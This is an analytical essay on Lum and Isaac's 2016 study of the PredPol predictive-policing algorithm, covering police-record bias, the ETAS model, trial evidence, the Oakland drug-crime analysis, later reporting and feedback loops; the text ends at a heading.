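# Lum and Isaac's "To Predict and Serve?" (2016): a study of predictive policing in Oakland

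## Police records and the PredPol algorithm

*To predict and serve?* is a short article about software used to decide where police patrol. The statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac published it on 10 October 2016 in *Significance*, a magazine of the Royal Statistical Society. Lum was then lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose work has been used by truth commissions and international criminal tribunals, and Isaac was a doctoral candidate at Michigan State University. They argued that a program trained on police records sends patrols back to places the police already watch closely, because the records show where police have recorded crime rather than where crime happens. In their test on Oakland's drug-crime records, these places were mostly lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. If the extra patrols find extra crime, the new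 records skew the next prediction further towards the same places.

Lum and Isaac tested a program from PredPol, a company later renamed Geolitica. Its place-based software forecasts where crime will be recorded, and police send patrols there. The term "predictive policing" also covers forecasts about people, as the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) explains. The National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) defines these person-based systems as ones that use data to predict who is more likely to commit a crime or become a victim of one. PredPol's maps don't name people, so any harm they cause comes from changing how much police attention a few city blocks receive.

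### What police records leave out

Isaac writes in his doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), that police records are neither a complete census of offences nor a random sample of them. Since the 1930s, official US crime statistics have been based on crimes known to the police, which are those that someone reported or an officer witnessed. Criminologists call the crimes unknown to the police the dark figure of crime.

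Crime maps based on police records can be misleading because the share of crimes that police record varies from place to place, and the records alone don't show by how much. A large dark figure, meaning the amount of crime that goes unrecorded, would not by itself change how neighbourhoods rank. If police recorded four in ten burglaries in every neighbourhood, the one with the most burglaries would still rank first.

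Part of the variation comes from whether victims report crimes. Baumer and Lauritsen, whom Isaac cites, used the national victim survey for 1973 to 2005 and found that police heard of 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives fairly similar figures of 48% for violent crime and 30% for property crime. In 2024, victims or others reported 75% of car thefts but only 41% of burglaries. Baumer and Lauritsen also found that non-white victims and male victims were much less likely to go to the police, and a British study found the same of unemployed and low-income residents. Reporting can also fall suddenly when people lose trust in the police. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, the city's minority neighbourhoods made a net 22,200 fewer emergency calls, by one estimate.

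Police are more likely to record a crime in a heavily patrolled area, as Lum explains in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). The starkest example in Isaac's review is New York's arrests for smoking marijuana in public. The police department adopted "broken windows" policing, a strategy of cracking down on minor offences, in the early 1990s, and such arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. By 2000 they made up 15% of all arrests in the city, according to Golub, Johnson and Dunlap's *Smoking marijuana in public*. Enforcement shifted from transit stations and the tourist areas of lower Manhattan to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens, and the highest proportion of arrests came in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. In 2003 the housing police made 3,769 such arrests, up from none in 1994, while the transit police made 57, down from 499 in 1995. The main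 change behind these figures was in police strategy.

Police departments also have reasons to make their numbers look good, and Isaac traces criticism of this back to the 1940s. One old method is to raise the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police solve. A department can do this by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until the case is solved.

These distortions can run in opposite directions. If residents of a poor neighbourhood seldom call the police, the records understate crime there, and a program trained on them would send too few patrols. If police patrol the neighbourhood heavily, the records overstate its crime relative to less patrolled districts. Which effect is larger depends on how the type of crime usually enters the database. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) distinguish reported incidents,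 which residents tell the police about, for instance by an emergency call, from discovered incidents, which officers observe themselves. Public marijuana smoking is almost always discovered, since there is rarely a victim to complain, while burglary is almost always reported.

The line between the two kinds of record is a little blurred, because police presence can also raise the number of crimes reported. A 1998 study by the economist Steven Levitt, covering 26 large American cities, found that 10% more officers per head went with a 1.54% rise in the rate at which households reported thefts, so the effect on that estimate is small. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum holds that the article's argument survives whichever kind of record a program uses, because uneven reporting would also bias the data. That seems right, but it shows only that the predictions will be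 off, not whether they will be skewed towards over-policed neighbourhoods.

### How the model works

PredPol's founders published their method, which is why outsiders could test it. The model is an epidemic-type aftershock sequence, or ETAS, which they borrowed from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake raises the chance of further tremors nearby for a while, and burglaries and car thefts show a similar pattern of near-repeats. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a police district into grid cells of 150 by 150 metres and give each cell a rate:

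λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − t_i))

The symbols mean the following.

- λ_n(t) is the predicted rate of recorded crime in cell n at time t, here in crimes per day.
- μ_n is the cell's background rate, which stays constant over the period that the model covers.
- t_i is the time of an earlier recorded crime in the same cell. The sum runs over all such crimes before t.
- θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that each crime directly sets off.
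- ω sets how fast the effect fades. The average delay between a crime and its direct follow-on is 1/ω.

Each recorded crime therefore immediately raises the cell's rate by θω, and this increase decays exponentially. Over all future time, the increase adds up to θ expected crimes. As long as θ is below 1, every chain of aftershocks eventually dies out. In this version of the model, a crime raises the rate only in its own cell.

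The records don't show which crimes are aftershocks, so the program estimates this using expectation-maximization. It starts from a guess at the parameters and alternates between two steps. In the first step, it calculates the probable origin of each crime. The probability that the crime belongs to the background is μ_n divided by the total rate at that moment, and the probability that an earlier crime triggered it is that earlier crime's contribution to the rate divided by the same total. In the second step, it recomputes the parameters from these probabilities. θ becomes the share of all crimes that count as aftershocks, 1/ω becomes the average delay between trigger and aftershock, and μ_n becomes the cell's number of background crimes divided by the length of the record. The program repeats both steps until the parameters stabilize.

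In the founders' trials, the program did this every day at 4 a.m., using the previous 365 days of records, a period the founders call subjective. It then ranked the cells by λ_n and flagged the top 20 on a map, which patrol commanders printed for their officers. For the Oakland run, Isaac and Lum (2016) describe a six-month window in slides also titled *To Predict and Serve?*.

The algorithm gives recent crime records more weight than older ones. With the made-up values θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a crime one day ago adds 0.02 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.018, to the cell's daily rate. A crime ten days ago adds about 0.007, and one thirty days ago adds about 0.001.

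In a hypothetical example, cell A has 20 recorded crimes from the past year, the latest thirty days ago, and the fitting procedure has classed 16 of them as background. Its background rate is 16/365, or about 0.044, and its total rate is about 0.045. Cell B has one recorded crime, which happened yesterday. No earlier crime in the cell could have triggered it, so it counts as background and gives a background rate of 1/365, or about 0.003. Yesterday's crime also adds 0.018 for its recency, which brings cell B's total rate to 0.021. That is less than half of cell A's rate, even though cell A has had no recorded crime for a month. Cell B would need three crimes in one day to overtake cell A.

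The founders' data suggest that, in practice, the algorithm's predictions depend heavily on the long record. In the Southwest division of the Los Angeles police, 97% of the cells that the algorithm flagged on a given day were flagged again the next day, and 62% were still flagged thirty days later. For the cells that a human analyst picked, the figures were 27% and 3%.

The weaknesses of police records enter the model through the background rate, which is in effect a count of past records. The formula has no term for how a record came about or how many officers were around to make it. Mohler and colleagues note that the model does not account for police intervention and suggest adding patrol times and locations in future versions. Ensign and colleagues write that PredPol predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered, since its data contain only those incidents. Lum does not fault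 the mathematics. "The algorithm did exactly what we asked; it learned patterns in the data," she told Science News, in *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. HRDAG adds that any reasonable model would have produced very similar predictions from the same records.

### The founders' case

PredPol's founders promoted the system as race-neutral because it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and no information about any person. The Markup (2021) quotes the company as saying that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other models. The formula does use only those inputs, but the company's conclusion does not follow. In a city where Black and white residents live in different districts, place is closely correlated with race. If police have recorded crime more thoroughly in some districts than in others, the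 program will reproduce that disparity even without data on race. The founders have a better argument about the choice of crimes. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, point out that most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery.

PredPol also had experimental results, which few vendors of such software had. Mohler and colleagues ran trials in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013, and in two divisions of the Kent police in England in early 2013. Two of the seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, three more sat on its advisory board, and the remaining two worked for the police forces being studied. The design was still careful. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst independently picked the same number of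 cells. In Los Angeles a random draw then decided which map the officers got, and the two maps looked alike, so officers did not know whose predictions they were following. They were told to use spare time to "get in the box".

To measure the effect on crime, the founders compared each division's daily count of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles with the minutes officers spent in the flagged cells. On days with the algorithm's map, 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that meant 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a drop of 7.4%. Brantingham and colleagues, who later used the same trial to study arrests, put the corresponding drop for the analysts' maps at 3.5%.

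Brantingham and colleagues concede that their data are not precise enough to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. The algorithm's 7.4% reduction was statistically significant and the analysts' 3.5% was not, but both estimates are imprecise. They differ by about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol, and the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.7, assuming the estimates are independent. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates criminal justice programmes, nevertheless states that the algorithm beat the analysts at preventing crime.

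The patrol-time figures are also hard to interpret. Officers received one of the two maps at random, but the time they spent in the marked cells depended on how many calls came in. Days with more crime leave less time for patrol, so crime would look lower on days with more patrol even if patrol had no effect. Comparing crime counts under the two maps avoids this problem, but the results are less impressive. The founders' tallies for the Foothill division show 346 crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9.

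The forecasting results are stronger. On days when officers did not have the predictions, and so patrols based on them could not affect the outcome, more crime occurred in the algorithm's cells than in the analysts' cells in every division where PredPol's founders compared the two.

| Division | Crimes inside the algorithm's cells | Crimes inside the analyst's cells | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone (Kent) | 9.8% | 6.8% | 1.4 |
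| Sevenoaks (Kent) | 6.8% | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Southwest (Los Angeles) | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.2 |

The percentages look small because the cells covered so little land, only 0.11% of Maidstone at any one time. The competing analyst in Kent spent three to four hours a day on the task, working mainly from what police knew about repeat offenders.

However, the founders counted a prediction as correct if a crime later appeared in the police database at that spot. They acknowledged that all the crimes in the trial are under-reported and said that this affected both sides of the comparison equally. That is a fair answer for a comparison between an algorithm and an analyst, but it does not address Lum and Isaac's objection, because a forecast that repeats the gaps in the records will score well against later records with the same gaps. Testing for this problem requires a neighbourhood-level estimate of crime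 from a source other than the police.

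## The Oakland study: method, findings and assumptions

Lum and Isaac estimated illegal drug use in Oakland, California. They compared their estimate with the city's police records and with the places where PredPol's algorithm would have sent patrols.

### The argument

Lum and Isaac start from the fact that police record more crime where they patrol more. A program trained on those records will rate a heavily patrolled neighbourhood as riskier than one that police seldom visit, even if both have the same amount of crime. They therefore write that the software predicts "future policing, not future crime". When police follow the predictions, they find drug crime, because people use drugs in most parts of a city. Those arrests and reports are added to the database, and the program then rates the same streets as even riskier. Lum calls this a vicious cycle in HRDAG's summary of the article.

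According to Science News, Lum was interested in statistical bias, meaning a sample that misrepresents the whole. This argument therefore doesn't depend on prejudiced officers or a faulty formula, and a police department can't answer it by showing that its officers act in good faith. The argument makes two claims that need separate evidence: that the algorithm reproduces the gaps in police records, and that the patrols it recommends widen those gaps. Lum and Isaac tested the first claim on Oakland's real records and the second in a simulation in which they added extra records.

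### Data and method

Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because a public health survey measures drug use independently of the police. A similar comparison is harder to find for property and violent crime, as they explain in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*. Drug possession also rarely has a victim who calls the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers look. Drug crime is therefore a good test of whether the algorithm corrects skewed records, though it can't show how skewed burglary records are.

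The police data came from OpenOakland, a group that has collected the department's crime reports since 2013. Lum and Isaac used the records for 2010 and 2011 to match the period of the survey and census data. (Isaac's dissertation gives the years as 2009 to 2011.) The article uses the term "drug arrests", but the data also included incidents that led to no arrest or citation, according to HRDAG's FAQ of November 2016. Lum says in the FAQ that she and Isaac had simplified the wording for general readers under a strict word limit. About 65% of the incidents involved possession, and the rest involved selling or distribution.

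The comparison figures came from the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH), which asks a representative sample of Americans aged 12 or older about their drug use. Lum and Isaac applied its results to a synthetic population, a set of simulated Oakland residents matched to census data on who lives where. If 9% of a demographic group use drugs nationally, each simulated resident in that group adds 0.09 to the estimated number of drug users in their grid cell.

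Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm for every day of 2011. Each day the algorithm predicted where police would record the most drug crime, and Lum and Isaac marked the top cells for "targeted policing", their term for the extra police attention those cells would get. In this run they left the Oakland records unchanged, which, as they state in their slides, amounts to assuming that the extra patrols would not lead to extra arrests.

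### What they found

Most drug crime in the police records was in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, two areas where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. According to the article, these areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. The estimated drug users, by contrast, lived all over the city, and their numbers varied mainly with population density. However, Isaac notes that the estimated number of users is also higher along International Boulevard.

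Ensign and colleagues, who reused Lum and Isaac's data, give figures for three regions of Oakland. The last column of this table divides the recorded incidents by the estimated drug use.

| Region of Oakland | Recorded drug incidents | Estimated incidents of drug use per day | Records per unit of estimated daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most records | 609 | 3.69 | 165 |
| Second most records | 379 | 2.82 | 134 |
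| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 | 3 |

The busiest region had 87 times as many records as the randomly chosen one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. Relative to estimated use, police made about 56 times as many records there.

According to HRDAG, the algorithm would have sent targeted policing almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. This is unsurprising because the formula relies on past police records, but it contradicts the founders' description of the program as race-neutral.

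Lum and Isaac also estimated how the extra patrols would have affected different groups. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and members of other racial groups at about 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. Low-income households would also have received more than their share of targeted policing. These ratios measure how much police attention each group's neighbourhoods would get, not whom officers would stop or arrest there.

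"Roughly equal" is a fair description of drug use among Black and white residents, but it leaves out some differences. In the 2011 national results from SAMHSA, the US health agency that runs the survey, 10.0% of Black respondents had used an illegal drug in the past month, compared with 8.7% of white, 8.4% of Hispanic and 3.8% of Asian respondents. Adjusting for the Black-white gap would lower the ratio of 2 to about 1.7. Differences by social position are larger. Among adults, the rate was 17.2% for the unemployed compared with 8.0% for full-time workers, and 11.1% for those who had not finished high school compared with 5.4% for college graduates. Some of the extra attention to poorer areas could therefore match a real difference in use, but that difference is far smaller than 56-fold.

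### How good is the baseline?

The estimates count drug users where they live, but police record incidents where they find them. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that comparing the two assumes people use drugs near home. In HRDAG's FAQ, they say that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs, often because people want to avoid the police. They add that most of the Oakland incidents were for possession, which is more likely than selling to happen near a person's home.

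This reply is only partly convincing. The two studies they cite for it are about people smoking cannabis in hollowed-out cigars and young women starting to use heroin, which is a narrow basis for a claim about all drug use in Oakland. A nightclub is also not a home. Someone who keeps drugs at home can be caught with them across town, and we can't tell from a possession charge where the person lives.

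Where people buy drugs also affects their risk of arrest. *Racial Differences in Marijuana-Users' Risk of Arrest in the United States* (2006) used the 2002 survey to compare how Black and white cannabis users bought the drug. Black users were more likely to buy outdoors (31% vs. 14%), from a stranger (30% vs. 9%) and away from home (61% vs. 48%). Poverty may also make drug use more visible. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement* (2022) suggests that poorer people may face a higher risk of arrest because they live in overcrowded homes or because using drugs in rented housing is risky for them.

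How much this weakens the study depends on the definition of drug crime. Possessing an illegal drug at home is an offence, and by that standard a map of where users live is a reasonable map of crime. Police will record more crime in a neighbourhood where users smoke on the pavement than in one where they smoke indoors, even if both groups break the law equally often. Lum and Isaac's point is that police records miss such hidden offences. But a police chief who wants to reduce open drug dealing has good reason to care about visible offences, and the survey doesn't show where those take place.

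The baseline also doesn't reflect anything peculiar to Oakland. It gives two blocks with the same mix of residents the same estimate, even if one has a serious heroin problem. Lum and Isaac did not observe drug use street by street, so the evenness of the estimated map is partly a product of their method.

Local differences in how many residents use drugs are very unlikely to explain the gap in the records, though. If only 2% of residents in Ensign and colleagues' randomly chosen region used drugs, the rate in the busiest region would have to be about 56 times as high, or 112%, for the records to reflect use equally well in both places. An open-air drug market is a more plausible explanation, because buyers and sellers from all over the city could produce hundreds of incidents on a few blocks. Estimates based on home addresses would not pick that up.

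Another weakness is that the baseline counts users rather than offences, and some users offend far more often than others. Burns, Caulkins and colleagues (2013), in *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use*, used the same 2011 survey as Lum and Isaac. They found that about a third of past-month cannabis users took the drug on at least 21 days of the month, and that this group accounted for the vast majority of all days of use. The type of offence also matters. Only about one in 3,000 occasions of cannabis use led to arrest, and Burns and colleagues suggest that buying the drug may be riskier.

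In their figures, Black people made up 13% of those who had used cannabis in the past year, but made 24% of the purchases and accounted for 23% of the drug arrests. White people made up 67% of users and accounted for 55% of purchases and 53% of arrests. Per user, Black people made about 2.2 times as many purchases as white people, slightly more than the twofold gap in targeted policing that Lum and Isaac found. If purchases, rather than rates of use, are the right measure of drug crime, much of the racial gap in Oakland might reflect a difference in offending.

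I would not go so far as to say that purchases explain the gap. <br>

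## Does the study apply to predictive policing as it was used?

Lum and Isaac tested PredPol on drug crime in Oakland, but Oakland's police never used the software, and the company advised its customers not to forecast drug crime. Their result applies to other cities only if the records those cities fed into the program had gaps like Oakland's and police acted on its predictions.

### The case against the study

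The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson made this objection in *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race*, published in The Appeal after a New York Times opinion article had cited the Oakland results. He called the study a "hypothetical model". He wrote that PredPol did not predict drug crimes or use arrests in its algorithm, because the company knew the results would be discriminatory.

Ferguson agreed that if Oakland's police had forecast crime from drug arrests, the forecasts would have been as discriminatory as the arrests. He also thought that forecasts based on crime reports could worsen over-policing in poor communities of colour. But he complained that critics are easy to dismiss when they attack a practice that doesn't exist. He was more worried about Chicago's "heat list", which scored individuals partly on their arrests.

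PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, had already said in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company avoided drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". Lum and Isaac make a very similar argument about drug records, but they disagree with the company about everything else in the database.

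Brantingham and colleagues argue that burglary, robbery and assault are different because victims report them. They write that if these records create a feedback loop, it pulls police towards places where residents are calling for help. I think this is the best argument against applying the Oakland result to PredPol in general. It is hard to see how burglary records could be 56 times as complete in one part of a city as in another.

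### Lum and Isaac's reply

Isaac and Lum replied to Ferguson in The Appeal that their argument applies to any police data left uncorrected for uneven recording, not only to drug records. They also pointed out that some police forces used PredPol for other offences that depend on officers' discretion. Their example was Kent in England, where the software was forecasting nuisance crimes and kept suggesting the same places, according to Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

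Lum and Isaac added that governments and people close to the vendors were interested in predicting drug crime. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, ran a forecasting contest in 2016 with over $1.2 million in prizes. One of its categories, "street crime", included drugs, gambling and prostitution. Teams led by PredPol co-founder George Mohler and by the lead data scientist of its competitor HunchLab won several prizes. Hamden, Connecticut, had asked vendors to bid for a contract to predict gang activity and drug crime. Lum and Isaac expected the opioid crisis to push more cities towards predictive policing.

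None of this shows that a police department was using PredPol to forecast drug crime. Better evidence came in 2021, when The Markup and Gizmodo analysed predictions that PredPol had left on an unsecured server. Four of the 38 agencies they studied had used the software for drug crime: Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Piscataway in New Jersey and Clovis in California. Piscataway received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions. MacDonald replied that the company advises agencies to leave such offences out, but that adding them later "is up to them". Piscataway's police chief did not recall receiving that advice. Ferguson was therefore right about the company's policy and about all but four of the agencies studied.

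The Markup's reporting also weakens the claim that PredPol's data came from victims. Departments sent the company an automatic feed of crime reports, which included incidents recorded by officers. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said that arrests at a low-income housing complex, some of them for trespassing, went into the algorithm along with emergency calls.

Victims don't all report crime at the same rate either, but the evidence conflicts on who reports less. Baumer and Lauritsen found that non-white victims were less likely to go to the police. The Markup cites more recent federal figures in which white victims of violent crime report less often than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more report 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. If the newer figures are right, records of reported crime make poorer neighbourhoods look somewhat worse relative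 to richer ones than they are. If victims in a poor district reported 50 crimes, victims in a richer district with the same amount of crime would report 44. That difference could decide which of two similar cells the program flags, but it is much smaller than the gap in Oakland's drug records.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues tested for bias using arrests from the Los Angeles trial. Officers were given either the algorithm's map or the analyst's at random, so any consistent difference in arrests should come from the maps.

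They found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests. For the three police divisions as a whole, the p-value was 0.70, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 70% of the time if the maps had no effect. For arrests inside the flagged cells, the p-value was 0.40. Total arrests in each division did not change significantly, but arrests inside the flagged cells roughly doubled when officers had the algorithm's map.

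| Division | Arrests in the analyst's cells | Arrests in the algorithm's cells | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analyst's cells | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, algorithm's cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The authors attribute the doubling to the algorithm's better forecasts, which sent officers to cells with more crime, where they made more arrests. Arrests per recorded crime were significantly lower in Foothill and not significantly different in the other two divisions. This is some evidence against the worry that officers in flagged cells go looking for minor offences. An officer who finds someone with drugs usually records both a crime and an arrest, so many such cases would have raised the number of arrests per recorded crime.

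The finding on ethnicity is weaker than it appears. Only about 3% of arrests on the analysts' days and 6% on the algorithm's days took place inside the flagged cells, so a change there would barely affect the totals for whole divisions. The number of arrests inside the cells is also too small to give a precise comparison. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analysts' cells and 76% in the algorithm's, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 percentage points lower to 17 points higher under the algorithm.

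A larger trial of the same kind couldn't show whether the algorithm is biased, because it would compare the algorithm with analysts who also work from police records. If officers following either map end up on over-policed streets, the ethnic mix of arrests will be the same under both. Black and Latino people made up 88% of the arrests in the analysts' cells and 90% in the algorithm's, but neither figure shows whether police were arresting them in proportion to their offending. Brantingham and colleagues concede this. Their study tests only whether replacing the analyst with the software changed who got arrested.

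It also leaves out most encounters with the police. By the authors' figures, the Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, of which only 1.6% are arrests. The authors acknowledge that stops and searches could have risen without a rise in arrests, but consider this improbable. They also limit their conclusion to reported property crime and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department forecasts discretionary offences or arrests instead, so they largely agree with Lum and Isaac on drug crime. Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol and were also directors, so they had a financial interest in the result.

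### Where the software sent patrols

The same two founders also co-wrote a study that supports part of Lum and Isaac's case. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, fitted a model to Indianapolis crime records from 2012 and used it to forecast each day of 2013. They forecast aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft, all crimes that victims commonly report. Each day they flagged the top 50 cells and measured how much patrol each ethnic group would receive:

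p_m = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_{g in K_t} z_{m,g} / Σ_g z_{m,g}

z_{m,g} is the number of residents of group m in cell g, K_t is the set of cells flagged on day t, and T is the number of days. p_m is the share of group m's residents who live in a flagged cell on an average day.

Depending on the crime, Latino residents would have received 2 to 4 times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The Black-white gap is similar to the twofold gap that Lum and Isaac estimated for Oakland, so unequal patrols can also result from data on crimes other than drug offenses. However, Indianapolis did not use these forecasts, and the model differed slightly from PredPol's. It estimated each cell's background rate partly from the number of white, Black and Hispanic residents nearby, whereas PredPol's software used no data on race.

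The researchers then built a "fair" version. An ordinary model picks the parameters that maximize L, a measure of how well it fits the crime records. The fair version maximizes L − χF, where F is the sum of the squared differences in p_m between each pair of groups, and χ sets the weight of this penalty. This made patrols nearly even, apart from gaps of 20% to 35% for assault and burglary, but it made the forecasts less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of crime in the flagged cells divided by the share of the city's area those cells cover, so random guessing scores 1. The ordinary model scored 30% to 250% higher than the fair one, but the fair one still scored between 6 and just over 15, compared with less than 3 for human analysts in the earlier trials.

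Whether the fair version is an improvement depends on why the records differ between neighbourhoods. If police have over-recorded crime in minority areas, part of the loss in accuracy is not real, because accuracy is measured against those biased records. If residents of those areas do suffer more crime, the fair version takes patrols away from victims. The researchers left the question open. MacDonald told The Markup that PredPol did not adopt the change because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company did not send the study to its police clients because, he said, it was independent academic work.

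The Oakland and Indianapolis results don't show where PredPol sent officers in practice. The Markup matched 5.9 million predictions that the company delivered between 2018 and 2021 to census block groups, which are areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. It then compared the most-targeted block groups with each jurisdiction as a whole. Black residents were over-represented in the most-targeted block groups in 25 of the 38 jurisdictions, Latino residents in 21 and white residents in 8. Low-income households were over-represented in at least 27.

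The pattern was common, but it did not hold in about ten jurisdictions, sometimes because the software was flagging shopping-centre car parks in wealthier areas. The median correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of a block group was only 0.16, and for the white share it was −0.26. In one extreme case, a block group in Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents received 12,187 predictions in under two years, or about 19 a day. PredPol blamed the department for setting up too many shifts.

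Unequal targeting does not prove that the predictions were wrong. If robbery is more common in poor neighbourhoods, police following an accurate forecast will patrol them more, and MacDonald said that residents of the targeted areas were simply reporting more crime. The Markup could not check whether the predicted crimes occurred, and it had no independent estimate of crime like the drug survey used in the Oakland study. Its data do show that PredPol's forecasts were unevenly distributed by race and income in most places, even though race was not an input.

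The Markup also compared arrest rates in predicted areas on days with and without a PredPol prediction, and found no difference in the 11 jurisdictions that supplied records. This could mean that the extra patrols were harmless or that there were few of them. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2% of predictions, according to records that may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, the police inspector general found that officers spent under a minute at most of the predicted locations. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they never passed the predictions on to individual officers.

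In *Algorithmic Policing* (2021), the economist Ranae Jabri found effects in a large, unnamed US jurisdiction. In November 2019 its police added burglary of homes and businesses to the crimes that PredPol used to choose cells. PredPol kept generating a list of cells based on the original crimes, but officers did not receive it. Jabri could therefore compare cells that officers had been told to patrol with similar cells that would have been on their maps without the change.

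Flagging a cell reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 cells per shift, or nearly 30%, but it also widened racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, arrests of white people fell while arrests of Black people did not clearly change. For traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, the additional arrests were disproportionately of Black people, although the evidence that traffic incidents rose overall is weak. Jabri had no record of where patrol cars went, so these are the effects of flagging a cell, not of a measured amount of patrol. They are still evidence that the predictions had some effect, and they suggest that the same patrols can both reduce crime and increase racial disparity.

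### Oakland's decision and what followed

Oakland did not deploy PredPol, though some accounts give the impression that it did. According to Motherboard, Tim Birch, the police department's head of research and planning, persuaded the mayor in January 2015 to earmark $150,000 for the software over two years. Paul Figueroa, the assistant chief, feared that it would focus police on certain neighbourhoods and damage public trust. Birch came to agree and withdrew the request in April 2015.

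In The Appeal, Isaac and Lum write that the city approved $158,400 for the software in its 2015–17 budget and that the police later "canceled the contract", partly over concerns that studies like theirs had substantiated. Motherboard instead describes a withdrawn funding request and mentions no contract. The money may have stayed in the budget after Birch changed his mind, but either way the police did not adopt the software. "To Predict and Serve?" cannot have influenced the decision, since it appeared eighteen months later. People may connect the two because Motherboard reported the decision in December 2016, two months after the study came out.

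Some press coverage of the article was careless. Mic ran a headline saying that PredPol "amplifies racially biased policing", although the study did not examine any police department that used PredPol. Mic also named the wrong survey as the source of the drug estimates and wrote that white people use illegal drugs at higher rates than minorities, although the 2011 survey did not show a higher rate for white people than for Black people. Mic did make clear that Oakland was not using the software.

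The article's influence on research is easier to trace. Brantingham and colleagues discuss it at length before presenting their arrest data, and the Indianapolis study argues for a fairer model partly by citing the feedback loop the article describes. The Markup calls the article "seminal" and had Lum and Isaac review a draft of its own methods.

The study's influence on policy is much less clear, because police departments had several reasons to drop PredPol. Milpitas, California, stopped using it in 2014, and nearby Richmond ended its contract in 2016 after finding no measurable effect on crime. Los Angeles, PredPol's original partner, stopped using the software in spring 2020. The department cited its budget, but the inspector general had been unable to determine whether the program worked, and protesters had called its data racist. Santa Cruz, an early customer, became the first US city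 to ban predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021, as *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts. Lum and Isaac contributed to the public criticism that preceded the bans, but that is not enough to show that their study led to them.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021. By the end of that year, 15 of the 38 agencies in The Markup's analysis were still customers, and two of those had stopped using the software. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and acquired some of its patents. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab under its earlier name. Ferguson told The Markup in 2021 that forecasting would continue inside larger police data products under other names. Researchers are still testing the method. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness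 and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) examines predictive policing systems in Baltimore.

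## When does the feedback loop arise?

Lum and Isaac also claimed that patrols make skewed records worse. In their simulation, they assumed that patrols would add 20% to the drug crime recorded in each targeted cell, and the predicted rates there rose further and further above those in the rest of Oakland. HRDAG goes further, saying that even a program that starts with representative data will make that data unrepresentative if police find extra crime wherever the program sends them.

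PredPol's founders expect patrols to reduce crime and therefore the number of records. Brantingham and colleagues cite experiments in which police presence prevented crime even when officers stopped nobody. The effect lasted a while after officers left and spread to nearby streets. Victims also report burglaries whether or not a patrol is close by. But the founders concede that a program trained on arrests could create a feedback loop, and Mohler and colleagues write that this type of model can amplify biased arrests.

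Patrols can prevent some crimes and uncover others. If they prevent a fraction d of the crime in a cell and raise the recording rate for the rest by a fraction g, the number of records is multiplied by (1 − d)(1 + g). The loop arises only if this factor is above 1. If patrols prevent a fifth of crimes, for example, the recording rate has to rise by more than a quarter. Police hear of about 41% of burglaries, so in this example that share would have to rise above 51%, which is unlikely because officers rarely come across a burglary in progress. But only about one in 3,000 occasions of cannabis use leads to arrest, so a few extra officers could easily double the number of drug records.

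### The urn model

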